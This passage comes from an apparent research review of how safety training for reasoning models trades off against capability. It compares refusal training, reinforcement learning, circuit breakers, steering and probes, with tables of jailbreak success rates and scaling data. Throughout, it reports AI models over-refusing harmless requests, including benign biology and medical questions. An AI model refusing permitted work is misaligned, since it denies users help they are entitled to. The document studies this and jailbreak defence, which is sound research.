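A likely cause of the loss is that the training text looks unlike anything the model would write, so fine-tuning on it pulls the model away from its usual way of reasoning on every subject, including mathematics. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training the model on the safety data, they had it rewrite each piece of thinking and each answer in its own words. They kept the original text when a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it.

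The method was tested on s1.1-7B with three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples. The reasoning score is the mean score on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. The safety score is the mean share of safe replies on three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data (%) | Reasoning, rewritten data (%) | Safety, original data (%) | Safety, rewritten data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
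| None | 57.8 | not applicable | 38.3 | not applicable |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss with DirectRefusal and more than half with R1-ACT, but only a fifth with STAR-1. Rewriting also slightly weakened the DirectRefusal defence, mainly against jailbreaks, where the share of safe replies fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. Even the best rewritten version scored 9 points below the undefended model.

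Two further experiments support the explanation. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's answers to mathematics problems grew less like those of the undefended model, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept 600 examples and rewrote a growing fraction of them, accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4%. The 16.4% and 29.0% results both used 600 original examples and should be about the same, so individual results may be off by ten points or more, but both trends are larger than that.

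The amount of training matters too. In one run the team trained only small added matrices, at a fifth of the learning rate, on the rewritten data. The model gave 98.7% safe replies and scored 59.2 on reasoning, with no loss from the defence. The matching run on the original data should show how much of this came from the rewriting, but its scores are identical to the undefended model's on all three safety tests and two of the reasoning tests. Either the training did nothing or the row contains a copying error.

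Lost skill and over-refusal had different causes. The model answered all of XSTest's harmless prompts before safety training, 81.2% after training on the original R1-ACT data, and 49.2% after training on the original STAR-1 data. R1-ACT includes harmless requests, which the model learns to judge as harmless and answer. These examples helped it keep answering other harmless requests but did little to preserve its mathematical skill, which R1-ACT damaged far more than STAR-1 did. A developer who fixes one of these problems therefore has to check for the other separately.

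After training on ten STAR-1 examples, 98.2% of the model's replies were safe, about the same as with 1,000 examples, but it answered only 30.2% of harmless XSTest prompts. So a very small safety dataset can avoid some of the drift in style and still cause severe over-refusal.

### Rewarding safety and correct answers together

Another remedy changes the training method. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A language model scores each reply to a harmful request on whether the thinking assesses safety, whether the text is free of harmful content, whether the thinking and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. For most of the ordinary problems, the reward depends on checkable results, such as a program's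 output.

The two goals can conflict within a single training step. Let r be the change to the weights that would improve reasoning, and s the change that would improve safety. The method replaces s with

corrected s = s − (min(0, s · r) / |r|²) × r

where s · r is negative when the safety change would harm reasoning. For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−3, 4), then s · r is −3 and the corrected change is (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The part that worked against reasoning has gone, and the rest of the safety change remains. When s · r is zero or positive, the formula leaves s alone.

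Sun and colleagues prove that, for small steps, this removes the loss of reasoning to a first approximation. They also drop the reasoning problems that conflict most with the safety change, to keep more of that change. This teaches safety more effectively, but it may give the least protection to the kinds of problem that safety training damages most.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the mean score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The correction made a modest difference. Without it, the model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Even with it, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a much larger drop than the 0.7 points in the mean.

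The undefended 7B model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless prompts from XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject. The method raised this to 47.7% when the training data contained no harmless look-alikes (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) and to 22.3% when it did. With look-alikes, the model refused fewer harmless prompts than with STAR-1 (35.0%) and was slightly safer, but its refusal rate was still nearly five times the original. The look-alikes came from FalseReject, one of the three tests, and the trained model still refused 39% of FalseReject's test prompts.

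### Over-refusal after safety training on reasoning models

A model that reasons better may not over-refuse less, even though it can think about what the user wants before deciding. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found little sign of such a benefit in four open reasoning models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. Switching thinking on changed the decision to answer or refuse for at most 30% of prompts, and it did not reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal on any model.

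They then applied six training-based defences to each model and measured attack success on 2,500 harmful prompts and over-refusal on 2,885 harmless ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B (%) | Phi-4-Reasoning (%) | GPT-OSS-20B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
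| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

No defence lowered both rates on any of these models, or on the fourth, Olmo-3-7B-Think, where all six raised over-refusal. Most lowered one rate but raised the other, and several raised both. The choice of defence still matters to a developer who needs a safer model, because RAPO did better than STAIR on both rates on Qwen3-8B.

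GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had already trained to be cautious, fared worst. Training on STAR-1 made it answer far more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones, as if the new data had overwritten the original safety training. A defence tested only on models with weak safety training may therefore behave quite differently on a commercial model.

ThinkSafe trains a model on safety reasoning that the model itself generated, which should avoid the style mismatch that Xie and colleagues blame for the safety tax. It still raised over-refusal on Qwen3-8B from 6.0% to 44.6%. Training data in the model's own style may preserve its mathematical ability without teaching it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

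### Acting on the activations of reasoning models

Researchers have tested activation-based defences on reasoning models, but these tests are less informative than those of refusal training. Reasoning models are harder to defend because their thinking can contain harmful detail even when the final answer is a refusal. A circuit breaker therefore has to act on the thinking as well as the answer, and its retain set has to include long chains of harmless reasoning.

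*SAFEPATH* (2025) adapted circuit breaking to reasoning models as a baseline. Another of its baselines, an unlearning method, gives equal weight to reducing harmful replies and to solving mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues took the same precaution, but Huang and colleagues' refusal training lacked it. However, a baseline is a weak guide to how well a method can work, particularly when the method is as hard to tune as circuit breaking.

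In Lu and colleagues' tests on two small reasoning models, ordinary circuit breaking did badly and X-Boundary did well. These results are weak evidence because some of the over-refusal figures are doubtful.

Steering is the other candidate. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses it to reduce unsafe output from reasoning models. *Self-Guard* (2026), which relates its defence to activation steering, measures the effect on skill with AIME, MATH and GPQA, much as Huang and colleagues did. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that intervening in the first few steps of reasoning kept accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics problems with images, level with the undefended model's. This kind of steering need not involve the activations, so the result is only indirect evidence about defences that act on them. In the same tests, LessThink, which cuts the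 thinking short, lowered accuracy by 15% on one model and 17.6% on another. That fits the damage from DirectRefusal, whose examples all contain the same brief thinking.

Results from Ri and colleagues suggest that probes could work on reasoning models. They trained a linear classifier on the activations at the first token of the thinking to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant replies, was between 76% and 88%. A probe could thus act before the model has written a long chain of thought. But this one predicts whether the model will refuse, and that decision is often the mistake a developer wants to correct.

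### Results by parameter count

The idea that safety training reduces small models' performance more than large ones' is several years old. Xie and colleagues credit Askell and colleagues with first studying an "alignment tax" in 2021. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported that preference training lowered small models' scores on many tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters kept or improved theirs. Both teams worked on chat models before reasoning training was introduced.

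Xie and colleagues provide a newer comparison, using s1.1 at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their published averages use different tests for the two sizes, so the table includes only the three tests used for both, with their arithmetic mean. Each cell gives the score before safety training, after training on the original DirectRefusal data, and after training on the rewritten data.

| Test | s1.1-7B (%) | s1.1-32B (%) |
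|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 39.9 → 25.8 → 37.9 | 60.1 → 35.4 → 47.0 |
| MATH500 | 81.4 → 10.2 → 65.6 | 92.6 → 74.4 → 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 → 26.6 → 71.1 | 94.1 → 58.1 → 88.3 |
| Mean | 67.4 → 20.9 → 58.2 | 82.3 → 56.0 → 73.4 |

With the original data, the small model lost 47 points on average and the large one lost 26. The small model lost far more in mathematics, but on GPQA it lost 14 points and the large model lost 25. The small model couldn't have lost many more on GPQA, since its score fell to 25.8%, about what guessing would earn. It lost 95% of its ability above guessing, compared with 70% for the large model. The cost on GPQA therefore appears to grow with model size when measured in points, but to shrink when measured as a share of ability above guessing.

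With the rewritten data, the average loss was about 9 points for both model sizes. The large model lost more than the small one on GPQA by either measure (13 points compared with 2), but less in mathematics. The effect of size therefore varied by task, even within one model family and training recipe.

The estimate also depends on how researchers run the tests. Huang and colleagues found that DirectRefusal lowered the 32B model's MATH500 score by 43 points, while Xie and colleagues found a loss of 18 points with the same data, learning rate and number of passes. That 25-point gap is larger than many of the differences between model sizes.

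Sun and colleagues report scores for three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The table shows the change in mean score across five tests, with the loss as a percentage of the undefended model's score in brackets. GRPO here means reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe replies.

| Defence | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 45.9 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| STAR-1 | −2.5 (5%) | −4.0 (6%) | −4.7 (6%) |
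| Alpha-Align | −2.0 (4%) | −5.6 (8%) | −9.0 (12%) |
| GRPO | −1.7 (4%) | −3.8 (6%) | −0.9 (1%) |
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 (1%) | +0.5 |

Alpha-Align, another reinforcement-learning method, is the clearest case of damage to capability that grew with model size. Its mean safety score was similar at all three sizes (68.7, 67.8 and 73.9), so the greater damage didn't come with much more safety. GRPO did the most damage at the middle size. Changes of a point or less mean little, because one AIME24 problem moves the average by about 0.7 points. The team also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, which suggests that refusal-style training doesn't have to damage a very large model much. But MMLU is a weak test of the long reasoning that earlier defences harmed.

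Only Lu and colleagues compared both strategies at two model sizes. Refusal training raised mean over-refusal by 38.5 points on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and by 42.4 points on the one with 14 billion, while circuit breaking raised it by 22.9 and 43.0 points. The scores for the larger model are suspiciously similar. If they are right, the increase hardly changed with size under refusal training, but almost doubled under circuit breaking at a similar attack success rate. Refusal training also lowered mathematics scores by 4.3 points on the smaller model but only 0.3 points on the larger one.

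Yunis and colleagues repeated their experiment on restricting a chatbot to one task, in this case sentiment analysis, with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models generally gave better results with every method, and the ranking of methods stayed much the same, except that the probe did poorly on the smallest models. The researchers suggest that small models compress information into fewer dimensions, which makes it harder for a small classifier to separate accepted from refused requests. This is a reason to expect probes to improve as models grow. However, the task is easy, and not all the circuit breaker settings could carry over, because the team usually targets layers 10 and 20 and the 1B model has only 16 layers.

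The experiments with the unlearning method RMU show no trend with size. In computer security, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr lost 50% of its ability above guessing and the 34-billion Yi lost 64%. Mixtral, which has about 47 billion parameters but uses only a quarter of them for each token, lost 40%. Yi also lost the most on the MMLU average. The models came from different developers and the team used different settings for them, so these differences can't be attributed to size.

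Public scores on a sample of OR-Bench, a benchmark by Cui and colleagues, allow comparisons within families of finished models from 2023 and 2024. The sample has 150 harmless prompts, which a model should answer, and 150 toxic ones, which it should refuse. The score appears to be the share of all 300 that the model handles correctly. Because the two groups are the same size, doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives Youden's J.

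| Family | Smaller → larger model | J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B → 13B → 70B | 0.15 → 0.05 → 0.00 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7B → 32B → 72B | 0.54 → 0.45 → 0.24 |
| Llama 3 | 8B → 70B | 0.39 → 0.54 |

The larger models in the Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families were worse at telling harmless prompts from toxic ones, but the larger Llama 3 model was better. Developers tune each size separately, so the pattern probably reflects their choices in safety training as much as size. A bigger model from the same family does not always over-refuse less.

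### Results by model generation

Successive versions of commercial models don't improve steadily either. On the same OR-Bench sample, J for three releases of GPT-3.5-turbo went from 0.21 to 0.67 and back to 0.44. For GPT-4, it rose from 0.75 to 0.84, then fell to 0.73 in the next release, and GPT-4o scored 0.63. These were all broadly similar products, so the swings more likely come from changes in safety training than in capability.

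Over a longer period, refusals of ordinary prompts that sound suspicious have fallen greatly, at least for Anthropic's models, while refusals in biology and medicine have risen. The table compares earlier and later models on the same tests, using results from Cui, An, Jordan, Okonkwo, Weidener and their colleagues.

| Harmless requests refused | Earlier model (%) | Later model (%) |
|---|---|---|
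| OR-Bench, hard subset | Claude 2.1: 99.8 | Claude Opus 5: 23.6 |
| PHTest, harmless prompts | Claude 3 Opus: 21 | Claude Opus 5: 4.8 |
| MedQA, medical examination questions | older Claude models: at most 0.4 | Claude Fable 5: 17.4 |
| RefusalBench, benign protein research | Claude Opus 4.5: 32.9 | Claude Opus 4.8: 57 |

The improvement on the first two tests may be partly an artefact. Cui and colleagues chose the hard subset from prompts that 2024 models refused, so later models would look better on it even if over-refusal in general had not changed. The prompts have also been public for two years, and developers can train on them. The teams scored refusals differently, but the fall from 99.8% to 23.6% is too large for scoring to explain.

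The rise in biology and medicine is harder to dismiss, because the questions were unrelated to the selection of over-refused prompts, but it doesn't show that a given defence does more damage to a stronger model. Between generations, a developer may change the model's size, its reasoning training, its safety data and the classifiers around it, and the tests measure only the combined result. The most plausible cause is that developers judged the newer models more dangerous in biology and guarded them more strictly. In that case, benign users of a more capable model face more refusals even if the defence is no less precise.

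Even at the same refusal rate, benign users lose more when the model is more capable. A biologist loses little when a weak model refuses, since its answer might have been poor, but much more when the model could have designed a useful enzyme.

### How firm the answer is for each strategy

There is good evidence that careless refusal training makes reasoning models less capable, and that the damage depends mostly on the data and method. The evidence that the damage grows with model size is mixed, because the smaller s1.1 model lost more ability in mathematics while the larger lost more in graduate-level science. Over-refusal persisted after nearly every defence tested on a reasoning model. Most of this evidence comes from models built on Qwen, which may not be typical, and GPT-OSS-20B behaved differently.

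The evidence is too thin to say whether the cost of defences that act on activations grows with model capability. Circuit breaking largely preserved the capabilities of small chat models, but its effect on long reasoning is less certain. Only one comparison suggests that over-refusal rises with model size, and some of its figures may be wrong. Probes have the best chance of avoiding a growing cost, because they leave the model's weights unchanged and seem to separate harmful from benign requests better in larger models.
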